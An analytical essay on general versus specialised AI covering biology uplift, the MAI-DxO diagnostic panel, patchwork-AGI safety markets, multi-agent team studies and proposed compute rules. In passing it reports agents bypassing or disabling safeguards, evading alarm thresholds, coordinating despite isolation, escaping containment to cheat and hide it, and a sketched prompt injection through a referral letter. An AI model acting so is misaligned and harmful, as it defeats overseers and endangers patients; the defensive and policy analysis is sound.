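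Studies have found mixed results on how much general models help beginners with biology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts who had no AI help on three of the four tests that had expert results. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so hosting a model does not guarantee effective control.

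Laboratory work was much harder to improve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to learn laboratory skills. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% (four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) of those with only the internet. These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The group with language models tended to get further through the individual steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the participants were learning manual skills, so it provides little evidence about how well a current agent can operate a protein model.

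The expertise required is therefore falling faster for design on a computer than for laboratory work. This weakens the reply that only specialists can use narrow tools, but it does not mean a beginner with an AI agent can make a biological weapon.

It also makes safeguards inside individual tools less dependable. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them, and recommends access limits, logging and human review for the riskiest combinations of agents and tools. The Forum and Righetti and colleagues also want companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. Screening can catch a dangerous order whether the design came from a specialist, a protein model or a general agent, but screeners will have to keep updating their methods as AI-designed sequences change.

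## A single-purpose product built from general models: medical diagnosis

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) only diagnoses patients, but it uses a general language model that could also write software or draft a contract. It differs in this way from a protein language model, which can do only one kind of thing but has many uses. Microsoft published MAI-DxO's results in the journal *Science* in October 2026.

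### How the system works a case

An earlier version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model plays all five doctors on a simulated panel. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

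A case goes as follows:

1. The system reads two or three sentences about a patient. One example is a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, whom antimicrobial drugs have not helped.
2. The panel estimates how likely each diagnosis is and debates what would best tell them apart.
3. It asks questions or orders up to three tests. In some versions it first sees an estimate of what the tests will cost, and can cancel them.
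4. It revises its estimates in the light of the answers and returns to step 2.
5. Once its confidence passes a threshold, it commits to a single diagnosis.

The revision in step 4 is meant to follow Bayes' rule. Suppose the panel gives disease A a probability of 60% and disease B 40%, and orders a test that is positive in 20% of people with A and 90% of people with B. After a positive result, the probability of B is

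(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.

Researchers built diagnostic programs on this rule decades ago, and some reached expert level in kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. The programs did not spread widely, partly because experts had to compile detailed probabilities for each field. MAI-DxO avoids that work by relying on what a general model has already learned.

In one test case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in all, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer and got the diagnosis right for $795.

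The panel's underlying model can be replaced. Nori and colleagues developed the panel mainly with GPT-4.1, obtained their main 2025 results with o3, and also tried models from Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026) names GPT-5 as the model that beat the doctors in the 2026 results.

### Results on simulated patients

The researchers tested the system on SDBench, which turns written case reports into exercises. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when the system or a human doctor asks for it. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the correct one. The hardest 304 cases come from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The *SDBench* page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues describes a second set drawn from anonymised hospital records.

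MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hardest cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians were at a disadvantage on the journal's cases, which its editors choose for their difficulty. In practice a general doctor would refer many such patients to a specialist, and the study did not include specialist teams. The gap on emergency cases was smaller, at 33 percentage points instead of 47, and is probably closer to the gap in an ordinary hospital. However, that comparison also used written records, not live patients.

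The journal's cases also include no patients who were healthy or had harmless complaints, so they cannot be used to measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. That rate matters a great deal in everyday medicine. If one patient in 100 has a serious disease, and a system detects every such case but wrongly flags 5% of the other patients, about five of every six patients it flags will not have the disease.

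The gatekeeper also raises doubts, because it invents a plausible result when someone orders a test that the original report doesn't mention. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses found problems in only eight, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. But the invented results fit the written case, while real results can be contradictory, late or wrong. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test how well the tool can triage people in emergency waiting rooms, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

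### How much comes from the general model

The 2025 results make it possible to separate the model's contribution from the panel's. The physicians in that study could not consult references and saw only the 56 newest journal cases, while the AI systems worked on all 304.

| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
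| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheapest version listed here | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised accuracy by about 29 points. Adding a single panel to o3 raised it by about three points, too little to rule out chance, but cut the cost of testing by 40%. The panel helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the later results depend heavily on the underlying model and that the system's gains are limited in emergency cases.

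So most of the accuracy comes from a general model that Microsoft did not have to train for medicine, and the specialised part mainly lowers the cost. This helps the design scale, because Microsoft can put a better general model into the same panel when one appears. It then has to repeat its safety tests, since the new model may fail in different ways.

For every 100 patients, going from the $2,396 version to the combined panels yields 5.6 more correct diagnoses and adds about $479,000 in tests, or roughly $85,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. Running the model costs only about 15 cents a case.

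### Which security benefits survive

MAI-DxO is narrow by purpose, and in the benchmark it is also narrow by access. Three of the advantages that people claim for single-purpose tools therefore survive:

- The system has few permitted tasks. It can ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, and the software around the model can reject anything else.
- It has a clear test. Each case has a known answer, so engineers can compare one version with the next.
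- It has few connections. It needs no mailbox, web browser or store of company files, so an attack like EchoLeak would find little to steal and no obvious way to send it out.

All three depend on the software around the model. The model keeps its other abilities, so anyone who got past that software could use it to write malicious code, for example. The model is also still vulnerable to prompt injection through patients' answers, referral letters and laboratory reports.

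An attacker could hide a false line in a referral letter saying that a scan has already confirmed kidney stones and that the patient needs strong painkillers. The attacker doesn't need a way to get data out, because the harm comes from the wrong diagnosis. The letter may also fool the panel's sceptical third doctor, because that doctor is the same model reading the same words. SDBench would not expose this weakness, because its gatekeeper never gives deliberately misleading answers.

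Such a system is also likely to gain more access once it enters a hospital. *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (冯, 2026) describes MIRA, a medical agent from Heidelberg University Hospital that can read patient records, prescribe drugs, arrange surgery and admit patients, choosing from more than 85,000 options. In simulations based on over 500 emergency cases, it diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six doctors from several specialties. MIRA's purpose is as narrow as MAI-DxO's, but an attacker who took control of it through a hidden instruction could do much more damage. A hospital could limit that damage by requiring a doctor to approve any prescription the agent proposes.

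### General and specialised models compared

Specialised programs have sometimes outperformed general models at diagnosis. Since 1984, Massachusetts General Hospital has been developing one such program, DXplain, which ranks possible diagnoses using thousands of disease profiles. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with popular language models, and Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI* reports that DXplain performed better. The researchers work in the hospital laboratory that studies such systems, so an independent replication would be useful.

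*LungDiag* describes a program that diagnoses only respiratory diseases from health records. On 110 records, the program's first-choice diagnoses had an F1 score of 0.745. F1 penalises both missed and wrong diagnoses, and a perfect score is 1. ChatGPT 4.0 scored 0.440, and the best of nine respiratory physicians scored 0.541. ChatGPT's score rose to 0.618 when the researchers gave it extra help with the data, so part of the gap came from how they used it. Physicians working with LungDiag scored highest, at 0.834.

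In these comparisons, specialised systems beat general models that are now old. The results are most convincing where the range of diseases is limited and the records follow a regular format. General models have the advantage when nobody knows in advance which specialty a case belongs to, as with the patient who drank hand sanitizer. Nori and colleagues attribute the leading models' high scores to their combination of a generalist's range and a specialist's depth.

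General and specialised models may differ little in running costs. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, which covers 4,917 cases and ten languages, reports a cost of about $154 for GPT-4o. The study also ran Meditron3, a medical model, on two high-end chips for about 18 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $72, not counting the staff needed to manage the machines. Meditron3 is adapted from Meta's general Llama model, so even this comparison is between a general model and a specialised product made from one.

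Specialised systems made an early breakthrough in geometry. AlphaGeometry and its successor solved mathematical Olympiad-level problems by pairing a learned model, which suggested steps, with a symbolic engine that worked out their consequences. General models can now prove theorems too, so specialisation is no longer the only way to do it. Protein design still depends on specialised models, even when general models plan the work, as in the tests by Cai and colleagues.

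### A society of small experts

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose *domain-specific superintelligence*, meaning small models that each surpass people in one field, with an orchestrator to coordinate them. They think developers should build these systems instead of trying to put everything into one giant model.

Belova and colleagues begin their argument with energy. Training a model happens once, but people use a popular model constantly, and this use now takes more energy than training. Models that reason at length before answering use even more. The authors also point to strained local power grids, water consumption and the concentration of AI development in a few rich companies. They expect energy use to fall by orders of magnitude if only the relevant small models run for each question. Some models could then run on a phone or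 a hospital's own computers, so private records would not have to leave the building.

The computation for each word a model produces is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use. Suppose an orchestrator and three specialists have 10 billion parameters each, and each model writes as much as one large model with a trillion parameters would. Together they use about 4% of the large model's computation, or 40% if they need ten rounds of discussion to agree. Large models can also activate only some of their parameters for each word, which would shrink the smaller models' advantage further.

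Belova and colleagues accept that small models trained on good specialist text can often recall a field's facts without reasoning well about them. This fits the finding of Michaud and colleagues that narrow training can fail on hard tasks. Belova and colleagues propose starting with explicit knowledge, such as a *knowledge graph*, which maps facts and the relations between them. A medical graph might record that one drug blocks an enzyme and that the enzyme breaks down a second drug. A program can follow those two links to generate a question about taking both drugs and an answer that it can check against the graph. Thousands of such questions would then train the small model to combine facts.

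As evidence for parts of this plan, Belova and colleagues cite the success of the geometry systems and studies in which models trained on carefully selected data beat models trained on much larger and messier collections. The complete society is still a proposal, for which they suggest tests and research directions. They also argue that general models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have rigorous formal structures. The diagnostic results count against this claim, since o3 alone solved more than three quarters of the hardest cases while choosing its own questions and tests.

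The cost argument is also weak in diagnosis. A free specialist model would save 15 cents a case but lose many times that if it ordered one unnecessary scan. The argument is much stronger for cheap, frequent jobs such as translating messages or sorting support requests, where running the model may be the main expense.

The whole proposed society depends on the orchestrator, which Belova and colleagues imagine as a lightweight general-purpose model. In the hand sanitizer case, it might have sent the patient's details to specialists in addiction and infection but not to one in poisons, and even excellent specialists would then have answered the wrong question. The orchestrator also reads everything that users and specialists write, so a hidden instruction that misleads it could affect the whole system. A small model may be a poor choice for this role, because Peters-Gill and colleagues found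 that the most capable planners generally lost the least performance when isolated from untrusted text.

Belova and colleagues expect that a society with enough specialists would approach the breadth of artificial general intelligence. Their design might therefore make general ability cheaper and easier to update, but it would not keep AI as a whole narrow.

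## General ability from many specialised agents

Belova and colleagues want developers to build a society of specialists on purpose. A similar network might form without a plan, as companies connect their agents to save money or to do work that no single agent can do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this the *patchwork AGI hypothesis* in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and argue that a network of agents may reach that level before any of its members does. They cite Drexler's services as a forerunner. They worry most about a network that nobody designed as a whole, because the developers of a planned one could build in safeguards.

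### A report by four agents

They illustrate the idea with a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the job and asks agent B for data. Agent B has a search tool and finds market news and company filings.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
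4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

No agent could produce the report alone, so financial analysis is an ability of the group. But the agents seem to differ mainly in their tools. One general model could do all four jobs if it had a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code, so the example is better evidence about combining access to tools than about combining abilities.

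Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to differ for other reasons too. Developers often surround a model with software that guides it through one kind of work, which can make it worse at other kinds. A leading model is also too expensive for most jobs, so companies will buy cheaper specialised agents and need orchestrators to choose among them. Agents might instead hire one another in a market without an orchestrator, or hire people for narrow or physical tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would count a network that includes people as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents still set the objectives.

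All of this depends on agents being cheap to connect. Suppose a company has 100 agents and pays $1,000 to connect each pair. Connecting all 4,950 pairs would cost about $5 million. Adapting every agent to one shared protocol, for $1,000 each, would cost $100,000. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another, are early protocols of this kind. Tomašev and colleagues think high connection costs would delay general ability, while very low costs might let the network grow faster than its safeguards. A better orchestrator could also suddenly increase the network's ability by using existing agents more effectively.

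### What tests of single systems would miss

The developer of one general system can test it before release and hold it back if it crosses a danger threshold. In a patchwork, each agent could rightly pass its own test, and general ability would appear only after other people connected them. Security can also fail only once agents are connected, as the theorem about agents using CaMeL proves for one property. Testing every combination is impractical, since 50 agents can form 230,300 teams of four. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that two models that each succeeded at a harmful coding task about 3% of the time or less succeeded 43% of the time when combined.

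It would also be harder to say who is responsible. If the financial report contains a false revenue figure and an investor loses money, the fault might lie with agent C's developer, the company that ran agent A or whoever published the filing. Tomašev and colleagues look to company law, under which a firm can be liable as a single entity. That solution would be harder to apply to agents from several owners that work together only once.

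General ability might even arrive without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for these signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a broad enough range of mental abilities.
- The most capable groups of agents complete increasingly complex tasks.
- New combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability at a growing rate.
- A stable group of agents that exchange a lot of data forms within the network. They call this an "intelligence core".

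The four-agent team already meets the first condition for one kind of work, so much depends on what counts as broad enough. Tomašev and colleagues give no figure for this. Monitors would also need to know what each member can do alone. A core would be hard to track if its agents copied themselves, started helper agents or disappeared. Advanced agents might learn to stay just below a fixed alarm threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds secret and changing them.

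### Four layers of defence

They propose that agents do business in a controlled online market with four layers of defence:

- Market rules tie each agent to a legal owner and make it deposit money that it loses if it misbehaves. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop activity when it rises dangerously fast.
- Each agent has to meet minimum standards to take part. It must resist attacks, let authorised people stop it and run inside its own sandbox.
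- Monitoring software and independent human overseers look for collusion, concentrations of computing power and signs of emerging general ability.
- Institutions outside the market assign legal liability, require insurance and coordinate rules between countries.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers work well together only if they tend to fail for different reasons. These layers may not, because the monitors rely on records that the market produces, and anyone who falsified those records would weaken both layers. The market would also need some central infrastructure, which powerful people or the patchwork itself might capture.

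### Insulation and its price

*Insulation*, one of the market rules, separates the agents from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person checks their payments, messages and code before these affect anything outside the market. Firewalls also divide the market internally, so an agent that runs code, for example, would have to use a slow, monitored gateway to call one that provides data.

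In the financial example, agent B would get filings from an approved source instead of the open web. Agent D would request figures through the internal gateway, and an analyst would approve the finished report. With this insulation, the agents could still combine their skills, and the analyst would have little extra work, since they would probably have read the report anyway.

Reviewing the agents' actions would take much more labour if they traded shares or ran a warehouse. If a market produces a million actions a day and one reviewer can check 500, checking them all would take 2,000 reviewers. Twenty reviewers could check 1%, but software would have to pick out the actions that most needed review. Tomašev and colleagues call this tension between safety and usefulness the "leakage problem", since every channel that lets the agents do something useful could also let something dangerous out.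 They consider a partly open market more practical than a sealed one and suggest starting with narrow, well-defined uses. They also warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers.

The internal firewalls prevent agents from working together on useful tasks as well as harmful ones. They may also fail. In the Hugging Face intrusion, roughly 700 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to coordinate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), which summarises METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

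An insulated market can therefore keep the benefit of connecting agents, at least when they produce information that a person will check. A bigger weakness is that companies can connect their agents elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues see a related danger inside the market, where careful agents may be slower and more expensive than careless ones. They propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but these would have little effect on companies that never join the market.

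### When teams beat a single agent

*Distributional AGI Safety* reports no experiments, but other researchers have compared teams of agents with single agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested four team designs on six kinds of task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran 260 configurations and gave teams and single agents similar computing budgets. The table compares the success rates of the best and worst team designs with a single agent's on five of the tasks.

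| Task | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft environment | −39% | −70% |

Results on the sixth task, operating a computer through typed commands, were also mixed.

The percentages are relative. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% on average and a team under an orchestrator scored 63.1%. The example of Tomašev and colleagues involves this kind of work, which suits a team because several agents can research different questions at once. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent asked to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting was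 necessary.

Adding agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models in this experiment included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Leading models have improved a great deal since then, so teams of agents might now help less on the same tasks. The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems per configuration, so small differences in those results are weak evidence.

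Kim and colleagues also report that teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams under an orchestrator that checked their work amplified them 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Central checking reduced both the extra work and the share of failed tasks.

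### Paying for more answers

A team produces more text than a single agent, so it may do better just because it gets more attempts. In *PACE* (2026), Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviews nine studies for this effect. Of 123 cases in which a team beat a single answer from one model, the team no longer won in 53 when the model could answer several times. Teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that allowed repeated answers or matched the team's budget.

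In one of the reviewed studies, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated reached 71.5%. A simple vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, reached 74.7%. The debate looked helpful compared with a single answer, but it was less accurate than the vote and required more computation.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of separate answers that would cost as much as a debate:

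KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the length of one answer divided by the combined length of one prompt and answer. In each round after the first, every agent also reads the others' latest messages. If five agents debate for two rounds, and prompts and answers are equally long, the debate takes as much computation as 10 + 10 = 20 separate answers. A vote among 20 answers would therefore be a fairer comparison than a single answer.

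*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports this conclusion for questions that require several linked steps. Across three model families, single agents matched or beat teams with the same reasoning budget. One likely reason is that an agent loses information when it condenses what it knows into a message.

Discussion helps more when agents start with different evidence. Suppose three agents each hold one random binary digit and need the parity of all three. Any two of them can only guess, but all three together can work out the answer with certainty. Testing every pair would therefore not reveal the group's ability. But dividing the evidence does not guarantee success. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents different parts of the evidence for a four-choice question, they did worse than random guessing.

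A team's design also affects its performance. *An Exact Generate-Transform Decomposition of Small-LLM Team Scaling Across Orchestration Architectures* (2026) examines teams of small models on arithmetic word problems. A design in which some members propose answers and others criticise them did worse than the best alternative when teams had three members, but beat every other design by 5.7 to 10.2 percentage points when they had 30. On multiple-choice questions, no design gained much from extra members.

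### Specialists that do not complement one another

Many of these teams used copies of one general model, so they do not test whether specialists have complementary skills. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, comparing 23 models, including four specialised in science, on difficult science questions. The general model Llama 3.1 8B did better than versions fine-tuned for physics and chemistry, even in those subjects.

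Marjanović and colleagues also calculated the score a group could achieve if a perfect judge chose the correct answer whenever any member had it. Larger groups could score higher by this measure. But when the researchers combined the models using real methods (a program that chose which model to ask, a vote, and a judge model), adding more models nearly always lowered the score, often below that of the best member. Groups of models from a single family usually came closest to beating their best member.

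The physics and chemistry models were small, so the result doesn't rule out useful specialists. A protein model, for example, can make predictions that an ordinary language model can't. But fine-tuning a general model for a subject evidently doesn't guarantee the complementary skills that the patchwork hypothesis requires.

Even when a team has an expert, the other members may not defer to it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, let four different models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. On five tests, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. These losses are relative, so a team that scored 60% when its best member scored 80% would have a 25% loss. The models tended to compromise between expert and non-expert opinions, and larger teams did worse. This tendency to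 compromise also made the teams more secure in one respect, because a member instructed to sabotage the discussion did little damage.

Assigned roles can work better than open discussion. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) describes pairs in which one model plans and another carries out the plan. Pairs of different models scored up to 27.8 points higher on a test of tool use and 16.7 higher on Olympiad-level mathematics than pairs of identical models at the same cost. Swapping the two models' roles could turn a gain into a loss. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that the strongest models often make similar predictions, so a slightly weaker but different model can improve a team.

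These results support a more limited claim than the patchwork hypothesis. Connecting agents can help a great deal when a job divides into parallel parts and someone has matched the agents to their roles. A network that forms without a plan may meet neither condition.

### An argument from theory

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems of specialised agents are a better route to AGI than ever-larger single models. They support this with mathematical arguments rather than experiments.

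The first argument for specialised agents is that a single model has to compromise between tasks. Suppose one task works best when a parameter is 0 and another when it is 1. A model that uses the same parameter for both tasks might end up with 0.5, which is wrong for both, while two specialists could each use the right value.

The second argument is that specialists need less training data. Liao and colleagues assume that a model's error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D), where N is the number of training examples and D is the number of dimensions in which the problem can vary. Halving the error then takes 2^D times as much data. A general model facing a 20-dimensional problem would need about a million times as much, while a specialist whose part of the problem has four dimensions would need only 16 times as much. They accept that with too many specialists, the system would more often send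 a question to the wrong one.

The comparison's assumptions favour the specialists. Each specialist starts with the few relevant dimensions of its task already identified, while the general model has to learn the whole space. The comparison also assumes that tasks share almost no structure, which Liao and colleagues call a "best-case analysis". The specialists' advantage shrinks as tasks overlap, and real tasks often do. For example, translation and legal research both need a good command of language.

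The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. The second assumes a model large enough to fit all its training examples, but such a model can treat different inputs differently, so it may not have to compromise between tasks. The physics and chemistry results of Marjanović and colleagues also give reason for doubt, because the general model outperformed the specialists in their own subjects.

Liao and colleagues blame the failures of current agent teams on poor design. That may be right, since good designs did much better than bad ones in several experiments. But if every failure counts as a design error, experiments can hardly disprove the theory. The theory shows that specialists could have a large advantage under favourable conditions, but not that real tasks meet those conditions.

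### Single models may get there first

The patchwork hypothesis also depends on single models' abilities staying too uneven for any one model to become general before a network does. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had a *time horizon* below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

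Single models, however, are improving quickly. The evaluation organisation METR first found that the length of the tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated that work for METR in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. At this pace, it is risky to assume that only a team of agents could handle long projects, though the pace doesn't prove that single models will become general first.

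Models still have uneven abilities. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such gaps support the patchwork hypothesis only if another agent in the network can fill them. If all the leading models have poor judgement, connecting them is unlikely to help, although agents in the network might hire people with better judgement.

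Tomašev and colleagues think their defences would also be useful if several general systems interacted. Such a network now looks more likely than one that gets its general ability from narrow agents alone, because companies already build teams from general models. Tests of single models would then catch more than the patchwork hypothesis implies, since each model would already have much of the team's ability. The tests could still miss what the models can do once they combine different tools or private information.

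## Rules that would allow tools and forbid autonomous general systems

Companies build teams of general-purpose agents because customers want them, so safer designs may need legal support. Some researchers have proposed rules that would leave most AI tools alone and restrict systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. The proposals continue a dispute that began in 2012 about whether a very intelligent system has to act at all.

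### Advice or action

The Singularity Institute, a small charity, expected superhuman AI to be an agent with a goal and wanted to work out how to make that goal harmless. In his review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute had neglected a safer possibility.

Karnofsky used *tool* to mean software that calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given the data it has, and then explains the result to a person. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. He argued that almost all software can run as a tool, and that a tool has no reason to trick its user because it isn't trying to bring anything about. He thought even AGI could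 work this way if programmers kept the calculation separate from the execution.

Karnofsky argued that a tool would not have to act on its own to gather data. It could treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect, perhaps with a few harmless actions approved in advance. He also considered the worry that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, and replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals. The remedy, in his view, is to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

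### Why tools might become agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect tools to lose to agents. One is that people are slow. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading program, for example, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. The other reason is that people may stop adding anything useful. In chess played by teams of people and computers, the humans once helped by choosing among the computer's suggestions, but by about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

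Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find an alloy's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. A program that tests random temperatures might need about a thousand tests, but one that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs only ten. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo learned to play like a professional by predicting human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

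The argument about learning proves less than it seems to, because many of the "actions" Gwern lists happen inside the computer, such as deciding which part of a picture to examine or how long to work on a problem. A program that chooses where to look in an X-ray is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Agent-like methods may therefore help developers build good tools that don't need to act in the world.

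A tool can also become an agent through the advice it gives. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan will consider all its owner's resources, including the AI itself. A shopkeeper who asks how to cut heating bills may get the sensible advice to let the software control the heating.

The spread of agents since 2024 has largely confirmed Gwern's economic argument. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* explains that developers are making their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. The evidence on learning is more mixed. Language models get much of their knowledge from predicting existing text, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture, but developers then use trial and error to make them better at long tasks.

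The spread of agents also exposes a weakness in Karnofsky's proposal. If calculating an answer and acting on it are separate steps, anyone can replace the step that displays the answer with one that carries it out, as in Rescorla's meeting-booking agent. But recent incidents support Karnofsky's view that agents are more dangerous than tools. Bengio's September 2026 article *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

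### Three properties and five tiers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to resist this pressure. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst dangers arise where three properties meet:

- A system is strong in *autonomy* if it can perform long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so. Self-driving cars qualify, but GPT-4 does not.
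- It is strong in *generality* if it has a wide scope, does things its developers did not specifically train it for and can learn new tasks. GPT-4 qualifies, but self-driving cars and the protein-structure model AlphaFold do not.
- It is strong in *intelligence* if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general system. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

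A person with all three can do a job unaided. Aguirre thinks an AI system with all three could replace people entirely and eventually escape their control. Systems with one or two can still do harm, but he considers them manageable. The table shows the rules he proposes. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
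|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, possibly an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on major risks, plus an off switch nobody can remove |
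| 4 | Above either cap on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre's scheme is less of a ban than his language suggests. He writes that the "Gate must remain closed" to full AGI, which he defines as matching or surpassing top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks. But tier 3 would let a company build a system strong in all three properties if it could guarantee safety. He expects few companies to manage this, and hopes that heavy liability will deter the rest. Only the caps on computation prohibit anything outright, and countries could agree to raise them.

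### Counting computation

Regulators can't measure intelligence directly, so Aguirre uses computation as a stand-in, counted in *FLOP* (single additions or multiplications). Companies would have to report any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and operate, or that ran at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, a speed that takes roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They would submit quarterly estimates at first, and chips would later certify the totals cryptographically.

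The caps would start at 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the total cap is about 50 times as high. A cluster running at the maximum speed would reach the total cap in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because very few companies make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. Chips could be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. The United States would first pause training runs above the cap, then negotiate with China and other countries to create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

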